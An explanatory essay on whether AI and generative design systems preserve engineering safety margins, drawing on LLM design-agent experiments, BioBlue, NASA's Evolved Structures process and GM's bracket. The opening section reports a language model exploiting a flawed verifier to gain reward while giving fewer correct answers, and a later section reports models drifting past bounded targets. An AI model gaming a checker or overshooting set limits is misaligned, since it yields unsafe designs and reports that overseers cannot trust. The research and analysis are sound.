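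Developers who drop the penalty for departing from the original model often argue that an automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically that when the check accepts some wrong answers, a model can earn more reward while giving fewer correct answers. A language model did so in an experiment. Wrong answers that pass add to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so growth in that share can lead to further growth. They also prove that no method using only the check's results can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking a loss of correct answers. This limit still applies with the penalty, which adds no information about which accepted answers are wrong.

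They propose auditing a sample of accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. For a design system, engineers could examine some of the parts that passed. If the check had missed buckling, for example, a better analysis would reveal the weak parts. But if the engineers judged the parts only by the design code, a bar trimmed to exactly 1.5 would still pass. To preserve more margin than the code requires, they would have to decide how much more they wanted.

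### Bounded tasks and competitive pressure

Whether a model that imitates people inherits their safety margins also depends on the request, because different requests lead it to imitate different people. A model asked for a bracket may produce something like an ordinary workshop bracket. If it is asked for the lightest possible bracket, it should produce what engineers make for that request, which probably resembles a racing-car part. The model would then leave out the ordinary bracket's extra strength by imitating engineers faithfully, without any later training to remove it.

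Asking an AI system for less may produce a more cautious design. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent pursuing its own goals. He argues that researchers can understand AI systems better by looking at how developers build them and what tasks the systems perform. In his model, general intelligence could come from many services working together. *AI Services CAIS* defines an AI service as one that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* extends the argument to language models.

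Design work fits this description fairly well. One service could propose a frame, another could check it, and an engineer could review the result before anything else happened. Neither service would need a goal beyond its current task. Ratti and Carpo report that, after about ten years of generative tools in architecture, humans still do the final evaluation and make the final judgement.

But a bounded task can still involve strong optimisation. An ordinary program that finds the lightest bar in a second and then stops is doing a bounded task, and it removes all the unstated margin. Drexler's argument gives more support to the claim that difficult engineering doesn't require an AI with open-ended ambitions than to the claim that such work will leave spare steel. To leave spare steel, the task would have to be bounded in another way, such as by setting a target safety factor of at least 2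 and giving no credit for a lighter bar once it meets that target.

Competition could push developers and their customers away from such targets. In the roof-bar example, a developer who kept the reference fixed would offer bars of 806 square millimetres, while a rival who replaced it nine times would offer bars of 614 square millimetres, which are 24% lighter and still pass the code. Developers have already let reasoning models depart further from human examples when staying close to them limited performance. Their goal was better test scores, but a firm selling design software would have a similar incentive if its customers compared products by weight.

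A building contractor might instead prefer a system whose designs don't have to be redone after late changes, and would then pay for some spare capacity. Safety itself is harder for a buyer to judge. Trimming the roof bar from 652 to 600 square millimetres saves 8% of the steel, which a buyer can see. It also makes failure more than 30 times as likely, but a customer who bought 100 bars of either size would probably never see one fail.

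## Experiments with AI systems that design structures

Few experiments have measured the safety margins in structures that AI systems design. Researchers mostly want more designs to pass a structural check, so they report margins as a side result or not at all. Their results still give some idea of what happens to spare strength. They also suggest that a system could lose the strength by accident, which neither prediction covers.

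### Generators that copy layouts and appearances

StructGAN, the generator of shear-wall layouts, learned to turn an architect's floor plan into an engineer's structural drawing. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* as the first system to use an image-translation network for this task. It learned by reducing a number called the loss, which at first depended on how closely its output resembled an engineer's drawing. Some of its creators later added a mechanical evaluator to the training, so that poor structural performance also increased the loss.

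Luo and colleagues report that changes like these made the layouts mechanically sounder. They also warn that such generators work only on buildings similar to those in the training data and cannot guarantee that a design meets every clause of a code.

The sounder layouts may not have kept the surplus strength in the engineers' drawings. When an evaluator contributes to the training loss, the safety margin depends on what the evaluator penalises as well as on the drawings. A penalty for swaying too far in an earthquake favours stiffer walls only until the building meets the limit, and a penalty for using concrete favours thinner walls.

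In *MechStyle*, Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025) measured how an object's strength changes when a generator optimizes only for its appearance. They chose 30 popular objects that were strong enough as published on Thingiverse, a website where people share 3D printing designs. The generator then restyled each object in six ways, such as "brick", "cactus" and "crochet". It moved points on the surface in small steps until the object looked more like the description.

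Faruqi and colleagues simulated dropping each object 1.5 metres onto a hard floor. They counted an object as broken if the stress anywhere in it exceeded 45.6 megapascals, the stress at which the printing plastic starts to deform permanently. Of the 180 restyled objects, 46 (26%) survived. In a pen holder restyled as brick, the stress reached four times the limit, a factor of safety of 0.25. The pen holder survived in the "green" style, which hardly changed its shape, and a phone stand with thicker parts survived in the brick style.

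This generator changed the object's surfaces without any information about which ones carried load, and most of the changes happened to weaken the object. Nobody had asked it to save plastic, so the loss of strength did not come from an attempt to cut excess material.

### Protecting the original strength

Faruqi and colleagues then ran finite-element analysis during the restyling and limited changes wherever the stress was high. They tried three rules. Two of them multiply each movement of the surface by a number that shrinks as the stress rises:

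linear rule: 1 − *s*

exponential rule: e^(−*s*/(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the local stress divided by a critical value. At half the critical value, the linear rule allows 50% of the movement and the exponential rule allows 37%. At nine-tenths, they allow 10% and about 0.01%. The researchers set the critical value at a fifth of the plastic's limit, a factor of safety of 5.

The wide gap between the critical value and the real limit was useful because the system couldn't check every step. A restyling step took under 3 seconds on average, while an analysis took 4.6 minutes, so the stress could rise unnoticed between checks.

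The third rule stops all movement at a point once the stress there reaches the highest stress in the original object. This comes close to preserving a human margin at the object's weakest point. If the original's highest stress was 20 megapascals, its factor of safety was about 2.3, and the rule is meant to keep it there even though nobody specified that number. But a region with a stress of only 2 megapascals could lose strength until its stress also reached 20, which would use up its spare capacity.

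With these rules, between 80% and 100% of the restyled objects survived simulated drops, depending on the rule and on when the system ran its analyses. The measured match to the requested style was not significantly worse, so keeping the lost strength would have changed the style little. These pass rates count the objects that stayed below the limit but don't measure how far below it they stayed. Faruqi and colleagues also note that a drop test doesn't reproduce the loads a particular object bears in use.

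### Design agents with a target range

Berger and colleagues gave their agents a much more explicit goal, which was to achieve a factor of safety between 2 and 5 with as little material as possible. They wrote 20 load cases, each specifying where a part is held, what forces act on it and what space it may fill. They then varied the size and the force in five steps each, which produced 500 problems. They tested four language models and then compared the full system with a version in which the agents saw pictures of the part but no finite-element results.

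| Model | Overbuilt without feedback | In range without feedback | Overbuilt with feedback | In range with feedback | Average factor in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 14% | 18% | 73% | 4.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 25% | 19% | 56% | 4.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 20% | 32% | 68% | 4.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 4.18 |

The remaining designs had a factor below 2. Without feedback, at least half of each model's designs were too strong, but these percentages come from only 27 designs. The only whole-number counts that match the percentages are 17 designs that were too strong, six in range and four too weak. Claude Sonnet's 50% is two designs out of four.

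With feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) fell within the range, compared with 22% without it. Berger and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The details are less certain, because no whole numbers of designs match both the total of 49 in 83 and the percentages for each model.

Without feedback, the models erred mostly on the heavy side. If a model were equally likely to miss the range in either direction, a split as uneven as 17 to 4 would happen less than 1% of the time. The models may have been deliberately cautious, or they may have reproduced the sturdy proportions of parts in their training data.

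They may also have been unable to relate thickness to force, like the imitator that specified the same roof bar for every load. Comparing the results at the five levels of force would help distinguish this explanation from caution.

### Starting heavy and stopping inside the range

The averages may mean that the agents started with heavy parts, trimmed them and stopped once the safety factor fell below 5. Berger and colleagues report that the factor typically began above the range and fell over several rounds as the volume of the part shrank. They also say that all four models tended to over-engineer, with factors close to the upper limit. An agent trying to use as little material as possible should have finished near 2.

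But the agents probably did not choose when to stop. A run appears to end with the first design that passes every check, and the strength check accepts any value from 2 to 5. The agents were told to use the least material, but no check required it. They received feedback that the part was overbuilt if the value was above 5, but had no further round to trim it once the value was within the range.

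Under such a rule, the final margin depends on the starting point and the size of the steps, as it did for the satisficer choosing a roof bar from a catalogue. Suppose a part starts with a safety factor of 8 and each revision removes a quarter of its strength. The factor falls to 6 and then to 4.5, where the run ends. If a part instead starts at 1 and each revision increases its strength by half, the factor rises to 1.5 and then to 2.25, where the run also ends. The second part has half the safety factor of the first, although the brief and the range are the same.

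The averages support this reading less strongly than they seem to. If every design had a safety factor between 2 and 5, an average of 4.97 would allow a standard deviation of no more than about 0.3, but Claude Opus's was reported as 1.6. The two Gemini models also have a slightly wider spread than the range allows. Although Berger and colleagues describe the designs as approved, the averages must include some that fell outside the range. An average near 5 may therefore combine designs that ended just inside the limit with others that never met it.

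Some of the excess also seems to come from difficulty with the task. Claude Opus used up its ten rounds without success in 16% of runs and Claude Sonnet in 13%. The most common failures were parts that went outside the permitted space, as Claude Sonnet's did 86% of the time, and parts whose pieces did not connect. An agent that spends its rounds repairing the geometry has fewer left to remove material. Claude Opus needed the most rounds on average, 6.0, and had the highest average factor. Gemini 3 Pro needed only 2.5 rounds and had an average factor of 4.18.

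*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) provides separate evidence that language models tend to search near where they start. It compared them with CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm, on a range of optimisation problems. The language models searched greedily and covered little of the available space. They did well enough on problems with many acceptable solutions, but worse than CMA-ES on physical tasks with isolated solutions. An agent that searches this way would tend to keep the proportions of its first proposal, including any that are larger than necessary.

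Berger and colleagues point out that topology optimisation solves the same problem, and it took about 19 seconds on their load cases. They compared its speed with the agents' speed but did not compare margins. A more revealing test would let the agents continue through all ten rounds, even after entering the range. If they then trimmed the part towards 2, the stopping rule would have produced the margin in the original experiment. Leaving it near 5 would be better evidence that the models themselves stop improving a design once it is good enough.

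### Holding a target without being stopped

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a bounded target when nothing ends the run. The models were put in simple simulated environments for 100 steps at a time. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a set level, as a body does with its temperature. In others, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals with diminishing returns.

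The models usually behaved well at first and clearly understood their goals, but later they often drifted. Some kept increasing a quantity past its set level, some concentrated on one goal and neglected the rest, and some repeated their own earlier actions in cycles. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures consistently resembled those of an optimiser with no upper limit, so confusion alone does not explain them.

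A factor of safety between 2 and 5 is also a bounded target, and balancing strength against weight involves several goals. If a design agent drifted in the same way over a long run, the effect on the margin would depend on which measure it focused on. It could keep adding strength long after the part was safe enough, or keep removing weight until an external check stopped it. Berger and colleagues' agents apparently stopped at the first success, so they never had to keep the factor of safety within the range afterward.

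The result may not apply to current design agents. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, only ten times each per test, and their environments involved no engineering. But the study weakens one argument for expecting AI systems to keep safety margins, which is that language models are safe from runaway optimisation because they learned to predict text.

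### Oversized on average and too weak in places

Luo and colleagues tested a system of five agents on 44 small design problems involving beams, trusses (frameworks of bars arranged in triangles) and building frames. Its designs had to meet the Chinese codes for steel and concrete. The experiment set no target range for the factor of safety, so it comes closer than Berger and colleagues' experiment to testing what a language model does when nobody specifies the margin.

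The researchers compared the full system with three versions in which the model received no feedback from a structural check. One used a single prompt, one used an agent with tools, and one used all five agents. Each met the code in 56.8% of runs, and their other results were almost identical.

| | Five agents without feedback | Five agents with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the code | 56.8% | 98.6% |
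| Average minimum factor of safety | 10.35 | 6.72 |
| Average material | 1.423 m³ | 1.341 m³ |
| Average quality score out of 100 | 63.8 | 71.4 |

The designs often failed the code even though their average factor was above 10, partly because the average combines very different structures. Without feedback, all 20 beams held at both ends or fixed at one end passed, as did five of the nine beams that ran across several supports, but none of the 15 trusses and frames passed.

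If the 19 designs that failed each had a safety factor of 0.8, the other 25 would need an average of about 17.6 to bring the overall average to 10.35. Extra strength in one design does not make another safer. A beam with three times the strength it needs may still fail because it sags further than the code allows.

Language models can also put strength in the wrong place because they miscalculate the forces. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested an older model, Llama 3.3, on calculating the forces on the supports of simple beams, and ran each problem 500 times. With a single load on a beam supported at both ends, the model was right 87% of the time on average. Its accuracy was much lower when the load was on a part of the beam that extended past the supports, and was below 10% in one group of these problems.

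In one of the wrong answers, the load was directly over one support, but the model assumed that both supports shared it equally. Suppose an engineer used that answer to design supports for a load of 10 kilonewtons and applied a safety factor of 1.5. Each support would be able to carry 7.5 kilonewtons, for a total of 15, but the one under the load would have to carry all 10 and would fail. Routinely adding spare strength does not correct this kind of mistake unless the addition is very large.

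When Liu and colleagues had the model write code for a structural analysis program instead of calculating the answer itself, accuracy rose above 99%.

### How the feedback trimmed the surplus

In Luo and colleagues' test, feedback raised compliance to 98.6% and reduced the average safety factor by about a third. The system worked in two stages. If a design broke the code, the first stage sent the model feedback on which limit the design exceeded, by how much, and in which direction to change it. For example, the feedback might be that a beam sagged 21% too far and needed a deeper section. The model had up to ten rounds to correct such faults.

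The second stage started if a design had a low overall score or did poorly on safety or economy. The model proposed three alternatives, each changing the design's weakest aspect by 10–30%, and the system kept the one with the highest score. The score combined safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. Economy depended partly on whether utilisation fell within a preferred band, and efficiency on how much of the available strength the structure used. A beam with a safety factor of 10 would therefore lose points for its unused strength.

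The scoring rule rewarded trimming, so the trimming is weak evidence about language models' own tendencies. Structural efficiency improved the most, rising from 48.5 to 61.5. The safety score also rose, from 76.7 to 83.8, even though the average factor of safety fell, presumably because more of the designs met the code. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the danger of using one score both to guide the design and to judge it, so they also report compliance, material and factors of safety.

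Material use fell by only 5.8%, much less than the safety factor did. This is partly because the strength of a rectangular beam in bending grows with the square of its depth, so removing a fifth of the depth saves a fifth of the material but reduces the strength by 36%. It is also because the system added material to the designs that had failed. These additions can be small because stiffness grows with the cube of the depth, so a beam that sags 21% too far needs to be only about 7% deeper.

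An average factor of 6.7 is still far more than the code requires, probably in large part because the rules limited each change. When a design scored poorly on economy, the model could not shrink a section by more than 25%. Cutting the depth of a rectangular beam by that much would lower its factor from 10.35 to about 5.8. Reaching the code's minimum would take several such cuts, and the second stage seems to have made only one selection per design.

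The first stage strengthened trusses and frames that started too weak until they passed, so one would expect them to finish with less surplus strength than the beams. Trusses had the highest average score, 77.7, which is consistent with their using most of their strength. Frames had the lowest, 64.8, which Luo and colleagues attribute to poor basic layouts that changing the cross-sections could not correct. Average safety factors for each type of structure would test this expectation better than the scores do.

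Without feedback, the model gave the same design each time it repeated a problem, so the 440 runs amount to only 44 designs. Luo and colleagues also divided the problems into those that started with undersized parts and those that started with adequate ones. This division does not fit their results, because eight of the beams they list as undersized belong to a group in which every design passed without feedback.

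### Removing the rule that put safety first

In the second stage, the full system did not let the model reduce a section or use a weaker material while the safety score was below 75. If safety and economy were both low, the model had to improve safety first. Luo and colleagues removed all such rules to see whether the model would sacrifice safety margin to save material. On nine problems, every run still met the code, and the average score fell only from 72.4 to 72.0.

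This test could hardly have detected a loss of unstated margin, because a beam trimmed from a safety factor of 6 to the code's minimum would still count as compliant. Luo and colleagues do not report the safety factor or the amount of material for this version, so their paper does not show whether the margin shrank.

Other protections remained in place. The first stage still repaired anything that broke the code, and the system still chose among the alternatives by a score that included safety and was capped at 60 for designs that violated the code. If a model had proposed a dangerous saving, the system would usually have chosen a different design. Even for compliance, nine problems are too few to rule out occasional failures. If one problem in four led to a failure, all nine would still pass about 7.5% of the time.

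Removing the first stage had a much larger effect, reducing compliance on the same nine problems from 100% to 71%. Meeting the required margin therefore depended heavily on repairing designs that failed the check. The instruction to put safety first had no noticeable effect.

### The checker and the model

Luo and colleagues attribute the high compliance to the external checker rather than the language model. Adding agents without feedback made no difference, and replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the full system again gave 100% compliance. They are cautious about the second result because it covers only five problems. About six of the 440 checked runs failed, all on frame designs. The system marked these designs as failures and left the decision to an engineer.

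The checker seems to deserve the credit for keeping required margin, so it matters who supplies it. But a checker can only judge the structure the model gives it. Two of StructGAN's creators, Wenjie Liao and Xinzheng Lu, have since worked on this problem with language-model agents. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on turning engineers' requests into structural models, analysing them and reporting the results.

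With only general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87% of runs, but it matched the intended structure in only 25%. If an agent omits a load or a support from the model, the analysis can show an ample factor of safety that doesn't apply to the structure that will be built. With specialised instructions and stricter validation, the agents completed the whole task correctly in 83% of runs, up from 22%.

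The choice of model still mattered in that test. Under the better procedure, success ranged from 50% for MiniMax-M3 to 97% for GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.5 at 91%. Luo and colleagues' problems were simpler, and their system showed the user a preview of the structure before analysing it, so their results may understate how much the choice of model matters.

The abilities of these systems are also changing quickly. In *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best model passed 50% of attempts at structural design tasks, and no model passed more than 35% across nine fields of engineering. The two margin experiments used newer models, but stronger ones have since replaced those too.

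Better models could increase or reduce the margins. If Berger and colleagues' agents overbuilt parts because they could not estimate stress, a model with better estimates would start closer to the range and leave less accidental surplus. A more capable model might also follow the request for least material more closely. But it would be less likely to leave a truss too weak while making a beam ten times as strong as necessary.

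### Designers trained on results

The agents in these experiments received their instructions and feedback in words, and nobody adjusted the underlying models to score better. Reinforcement learning would put much stronger pressure on a model to score well. Luo and colleagues cite a system by Fu, Gao and Wang (2024) that used reinforcement learning to design steel frames, and say it produced safe and economical designs within seconds. A frame could fit that description with a utilisation ratio of 0.6 or 1.0, so the description doesn't show whether the training removed unstated margin.

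Berger and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could eventually replace the written feedback in their system. The effect on the safety margin would depend on how they turned the present brief into a reward. If they gave one point for any safety factor from 2 to 5 and a small bonus for each gram saved, training would push the design towards a factor of 2. The present system stops once the factor is within that range, but the bonus would continue to favour lighter designs there.

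Without the bonus, every part inside the range would earn the same reward. Training would not push the model to make a part thinner once it was well inside the range, so the thickness would depend largely on the model's original habits. If its designs varied somewhat between attempts, training would also favour designs away from both ends of the range, since a part that fell below a factor of 2 would earn nothing. The model would then partly value the surplus above 2 as a margin, even though nobody had explicitly rewarded extra strength.

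## Generative design in aerospace, vehicles and buildings

Engineers already use topology optimisation to design parts for spacecraft and cars. Some of these parts have been physically tested, unlike the designs in the language-model experiments. One of the fullest public accounts comes from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where the engineer Ryan McClelland developed a process called Evolved Structures. Create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength* reports 60 NASA applications.

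### From requirements to a part at NASA

McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* describes a process in which an engineer first lists the requirements, including bolt positions, loads, materials and the lowest permitted vibration frequency, and notes where each one came from. The engineer then marks the volumes that the software must keep, such as the metal around a bolt, and those it must leave empty, such as the path of a light beam. Fusion 360, a commercial program from Autodesk, then determines where metal goes in the remaining space.

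During launch, the main loads come from acceleration. If nobody has calculated the acceleration for the mission, the engineer takes it from a table, which gives 68 times gravity for hardware of 1 kilogram or less and 22 times for hardware of 50 kilograms or more. The engineer applies the acceleration along each of three axes in turn, and the part has to meet its requirements in every case.

McClelland suggests starting with a minimum factor of safety of 2 to 3, although NASA's standard generally requires only 1.25 against permanent deformation and 1.4 against breaking. One reason for the higher setting is that the software optimises with a coarse model, which can underestimate the stress.

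A more detailed finite-element analysis follows. NASA engineers express its result as a margin of safety, which is usually defined as:

margin = allowable stress ÷ (required factor × calculated stress) − 1

A part that just meets the required factor of 1.4 has a margin of zero, and the guide accepts any positive margin. Suppose the optimiser produces a part with a factor of 2 against breaking, and the detailed analysis then finds a peak stress 40% higher than the coarse model did. The factor drops to 1.43 and the margin to 2%, so the part still passes. The process therefore enforces the factor of 1.4 but treats the factor of 2 only as a starting allowance for error.

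The calculated factor also depends on how the engineer reads the analysis. In one example from the guide, the stress is 232.5 megapascals at the edge of a bolted surface but 83 one element away. For metal that starts to deform at 240 megapascals, those stresses give factors of 1.03 and 2.9. The guide generally allows engineers to use the lower stress, because the model treats the bolted surface as perfectly rigid, which exaggerates the peak. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that a student who worked with McClelland found that denser meshes tended to give higher factors of safety. Published factors for such parts are hard to compare unless the analysts used the same settings.

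This check is generally enough for a prototype. Specialists examine flight parts more thoroughly, including how they respond to vibration, and 3D-printed parts may also need scans for internal flaws.

### Why NASA's bracket gained strength

McClelland usually tells the software to make a part as stiff as possible at a chosen mass, rather than as light as possible. This choice greatly affects the safety margin, as his best-documented example shows.

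The part is a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The bracket holds a 1.35-kilogram assembly that redirects light. It had to survive a parachute shock of 10 times gravity vertically (about 132 newtons) and 3 times gravity sideways. Its lowest natural frequency had to be above 100 hertz, and its target mass was 0.2 kilograms.

Two expert engineers spent two days on the problem and produced four designs. McClelland reports that with the software, one engineer needed about 30 minutes to enter the requirements, and the computation took about an hour. In his comparison, the third human design had a natural frequency of 240 hertz per kilogram, the generated bracket for milling had 740, and the generated bracket for 3D printing had 885. The highest stress was seven times lower in the milled version and nine times lower in the printed one.

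According to NASA slides, the highest stress in the third human design was 103 megapascals. If its aluminium deforms at 240 megapascals, its factor of safety was 2.3. The optimised part's stress was seven times lower, which would give a factor of about 16. The requirement was probably around 1.25, so the optimised part had a large strength margin that nobody had requested. The software had put the metal where it added the most stiffness, which also made the bracket strong.

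The margin would probably have been much smaller if the engineer had chosen the program's other main objective, which removes mass until the part is about to violate one of its limits. McClelland recommends that objective mainly for finding a mass target for a later stiffness run. He suggests starting the target at 20% of the mass the part supports and lowering it if stresses are low, sometimes to 5%. Each reduction uses up some of the surplus strength, and an engineer decides when to stop.

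The claimed gains are less certain than the surplus strength. The goal in the slides is to improve mass, stiffness or strength by 2 to 4 times and to cut development time and cost by about 10 times. McClelland reports gains of more than 3 and more than 10 times, respectively, for the bracket, and similar gains in 20 other applications. But the threefold figure excludes the fourth human design, which he considered too difficult to manufacture. That design reached 600 hertz per kilogram, so the milled bracket was only about 1.2 times as good. McClelland did the stress analysis for the human designs himself.

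NASA had four versions of the generated bracket made. The three that went through vibration tests had natural frequencies within 3% of the predictions. In load tests, the brackets generally failed at more than three times the predicted load, the opposite of what the optimizer's curse would produce. McClelland attributes this to the analysis judging each bracket by its single most stressed point, which was too pessimistic. The search also maximised stiffness, so it did not particularly favour designs whose strength the software had overestimated.

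The analysis predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one, but the milled one was significantly stronger, perhaps because the manufacturers' data for the printed metals were less accurate. The error was harmless because every bracket was stronger than it needed to be. If an engineer had used those data to trim each bracket to the minimum safety factor, the printed ones would have had the least protection against the error.

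### What "lighter and stronger" can mean

In 2018 General Motors (GM) presented a seat bracket its engineers had designed with Autodesk's software. The bracket secures seat-belt fasteners to seats and seats to the floor. Autodesk's *Driving a lighter, more efficient future of automotive part design at GM* says the software produced more than 150 alternatives, and GM chose one that replaced eight pieces with a single piece of stainless steel. GM spokesman David Darovitz told The Drive for *GM Explains Its Plans for 3D Printing Better Car Parts* that the new bracket was about 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the one GM was using.

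Those figures mean the new bracket has twice the old one's strength per kilogram (1.2 ÷ 0.6). They don't include the loads, the required factor of safety or the direction in which GM measured strength. A simple arm fixed to a wall, with a weight on its free end, shows why the direction matters.

Suppose the original arm is a solid bar with a cross-section 20 millimetres square. Because depth adds more bending strength than width, an optimiser given the hanging weight as its only load could change the bar to a blade 40 millimetres deep and 6 millimetres wide. The table compares the blade with the original bar and with a square tube about 24.8 millimetres across whose walls are 2.7 millimetres thick.

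| Arm | Weight | Strength under the hanging weight | Strength against a sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square bar | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blade | 60% | 120% | 18% |
| Square tube | 60% | 120% | 120% |

The blade and the tube are both 40% lighter than the original arm and 20% stronger under the listed load. The tube achieves this without losing strength in either direction, because it moves metal away from the middle of the bar, where metal adds little bending strength. The blade matches those figures but has 82% less sideways strength than the original. If the brief had required a solid arm to keep half of the original sideways strength, the weight saving would have been about 16% instead of 40%. If it had required all of that strength, the lightest solid arm would have weighed 6% more than the original.

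Even the tube is weaker than the solid bar in one way, because a hard knock could dent its thin wall more easily. A designer who had not thought about knocks would not see this weakness in the results.

GM's bracket could resemble either arm. The harmless explanation is plausible because GM replaced eight pieces with one, and overlapping plates and fasteners add weight without adding strength in proportion. But a joint can also stop a crack from spreading to the next piece, and a single piece has no joints. Determining whether GM gave up any protection would require the full list of loads or tests of the old and new brackets in several directions.

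The announcement also provides no service record. Darovitz described the bracket as a proof of concept and said the first GM parts designed this way would be for low-volume production. McClelland lists some drawbacks of metal printing that may explain the caution. Printed parts usually need heat treatment, their surfaces need finishing, and failed prints often have to be repeated.

The cabin partition that Airbus developed with Autodesk is another well-known example of a lighter part. It supports a folding crew seat, so it has to hold in a crash as well as in ordinary flight. As with the seat bracket, the weight saved does not by itself show how much spare strength remains in either condition.

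### When a load is missing from the list

NASA's guide documents a mild version of the problem. When a structure supports two components of very different weight, such as 10 kilograms and 0.5 kilograms, the software sometimes leaves the lighter component's mount unconnected to the rest of the part because the small load has too little influence on the result. McClelland suggests entering a larger load for the lighter component, connecting its mount by hand, or optimising again with the main structure already fixed in place.

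An engineer will notice a mount that is disconnected from the rest of the part, and the software often reports that the run did not finish properly. A missing load on a connected part can be much harder to spot. If an engineer forgets that an astronaut might kick a bracket, a load that the guide says should have its own case, the software removes metal needed only to withstand the kick. Fusion 360 then transfers the same list of loads to the detailed analysis, so the part passes that check even though no one considered the kick.

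A physical test will reveal that a design overlooked a load only if someone thinks to include that load in the test. A vibration test would probably expose a bracket that shakes too much, but it might not show what happens when a technician lifts the instrument by that bracket.

Even when the list contains the right forces, repeated loading can cause fatigue cracks in metal at a stress that it could easily withstand once. For welded steel, engineers commonly assume that the number of cycles to failure is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress. If an optimiser trimmed a part until its stress doubled, the part would last an eighth as long. The analysis of a single load could still show a factor of safety of 1.5, and the shorter life would appear only in a separate fatigue calculation.

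Toyota's work on a seat frame shows how much human knowledge goes into the list of forces. Autodesk's *Toyota brings a generative design seat frame to the next level* mentions collisions in which belts pull on the frame from different directions and passengers in the back hit the front seat. Someone who thought of a seat only as support for a sitting person would omit most of these forces.

NASA's engineers put some capacity back when they edit a design after the software has optimised it. The guide recommends adding spare threaded holes in useful places, because people assembling instruments often find they need somewhere to attach a cable or a thermal blanket. No requirement specifies a particular hole, so the holes are a deliberate but unstated margin. This margin survives because the process includes a human editing stage.

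Engineers also look for parts that seem too flimsy. In NASA's *Generative Design*, McClelland says the algorithm needs "a human eye" because it can sometimes make structures too thin. This check depends on the engineer's sense of what looks right, which may be less reliable for unfamiliar shapes than for ordinary plates and ribs.

### Human edits during the optimisation

Thickening parts of a finished, optimised design by hand can make it perform worse, according to research cited in *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites interviews in which a designer described thickening members that had seemed too thin. Its own method, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets the designer intervene earlier, so that the software can rearrange the rest of the structure around the change.

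Topology optimisation could matter most for buildings. Studies that Ha and colleagues cite used it to cut the concrete in structures by at least 25–30%. But engineers have used it less for buildings and bridges than for cars and aircraft, partly because they need to know they can trust the result, according to Winn in *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*.

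The software starts with the standard problem of making a structure as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material. It pauses after 50 rounds, and a neural network marks the region a designer would be most likely to change. The designer can adjust the region and set a larger minimum thickness inside it. The optimisation then runs again with that minimum as an extra limit.

Ha and colleagues tried this on an L-shaped bracket that could fill 20% of the available space. The longest bar, which was in compression, buckled first. The network marked this bar in a tenth of a second, and a user spent 15 seconds correcting the outline and raised the minimum thickness there from 4 to 12 units. The bracket's buckling load rose by 39%. The whole process took 344 seconds, compared with 329 for an ordinary optimisation that ran to the end.

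The bracket is a documented case of a missing limit. The software maximised stiffness, which did not include resistance to buckling, and left a long bar that buckled early. The user set a minimum thickness, which restored some of that resistance without adding material, because the total amount was fixed. This minimum worked as a required margin, and the user added it after seeing a weakness that the objective had left out.

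The 39% figure compares the finished bracket with the design at the 50-round pause, not with the ordinary design that took 329 seconds. It therefore has a different baseline from the 15-second figure. The second half of an ordinary run might have raised or lowered the buckling load. The buckling loads are also calculated for a perfect shape, and small flaws can reduce them.

The test included very little human feedback. No records of designers' choices existed, so the researchers generated 109,722 training examples by rule. One set marked the longest bar in each structure, and the other marked the joint where the most bars met. Winn describes the training data as probable human feedback about looks, performance and ease of manufacture, but the network learned to find those two geometric features. It found them only moderately well, averaging 0.58 for the bar and 0.45 for the joint on a scale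 where 1 means perfect overlap with the target region.

A program could apply the rule "thicken the longest bar" without a designer. The experiment therefore shows that an edit partway through can restore buckling strength with little penalty, but not that designers' judgement is better than a fixed rule. Ha and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave studies with real users for later.

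Asking for thicker metal can also reduce redundancy, another kind of spare capacity. In an example from an earlier version of the method, a user doubled the minimum thickness in a region with three thin bars, and the software replaced them with two thicker ones. The new bars were sturdier, but if one broke, only one would remain instead of two. To keep all three, the user would have had to specify that as well.

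Ha and colleagues argue that design systems will need to recognise when their objectives are incomplete and ask people for help. Their network does not do this yet, because it marks a region whether or not anything is wrong there. A designer can see a long, thin bar in a drawing, but the drawing may show no obvious sign of a sideways load that nobody told the software about. To catch that omission, the designer would have to ask what else could happen to the part.

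### Gaps in the industrial record

Most of the published figures come from people and companies with a reason to promote the method. McClelland developed NASA's process, and GM and Autodesk supplied the numbers for the seat bracket. Attention also goes mainly to successes, and a company whose generated part cracked in testing would have little reason to announce it. According to Additive Manufacturing's *Why GM's Electric Future Is Also an Additive Future*, dozens of publications covered the GM bracket, although it was only a proof of concept.

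Academic reviews do not fully solve this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Generative Design* (Peckham, Raines and colleagues, 2025) reviews 88 studies, selected from more than 14,000 publications for relevance and not as a representative sample. It cites three projects whose designs were more than 40%, 50% and 60% lighter than experts' designs. The mass removed could include surplus metal that added no safety, metal that was in the wrong place, and metal that would have carried a load missing from the design requirements.

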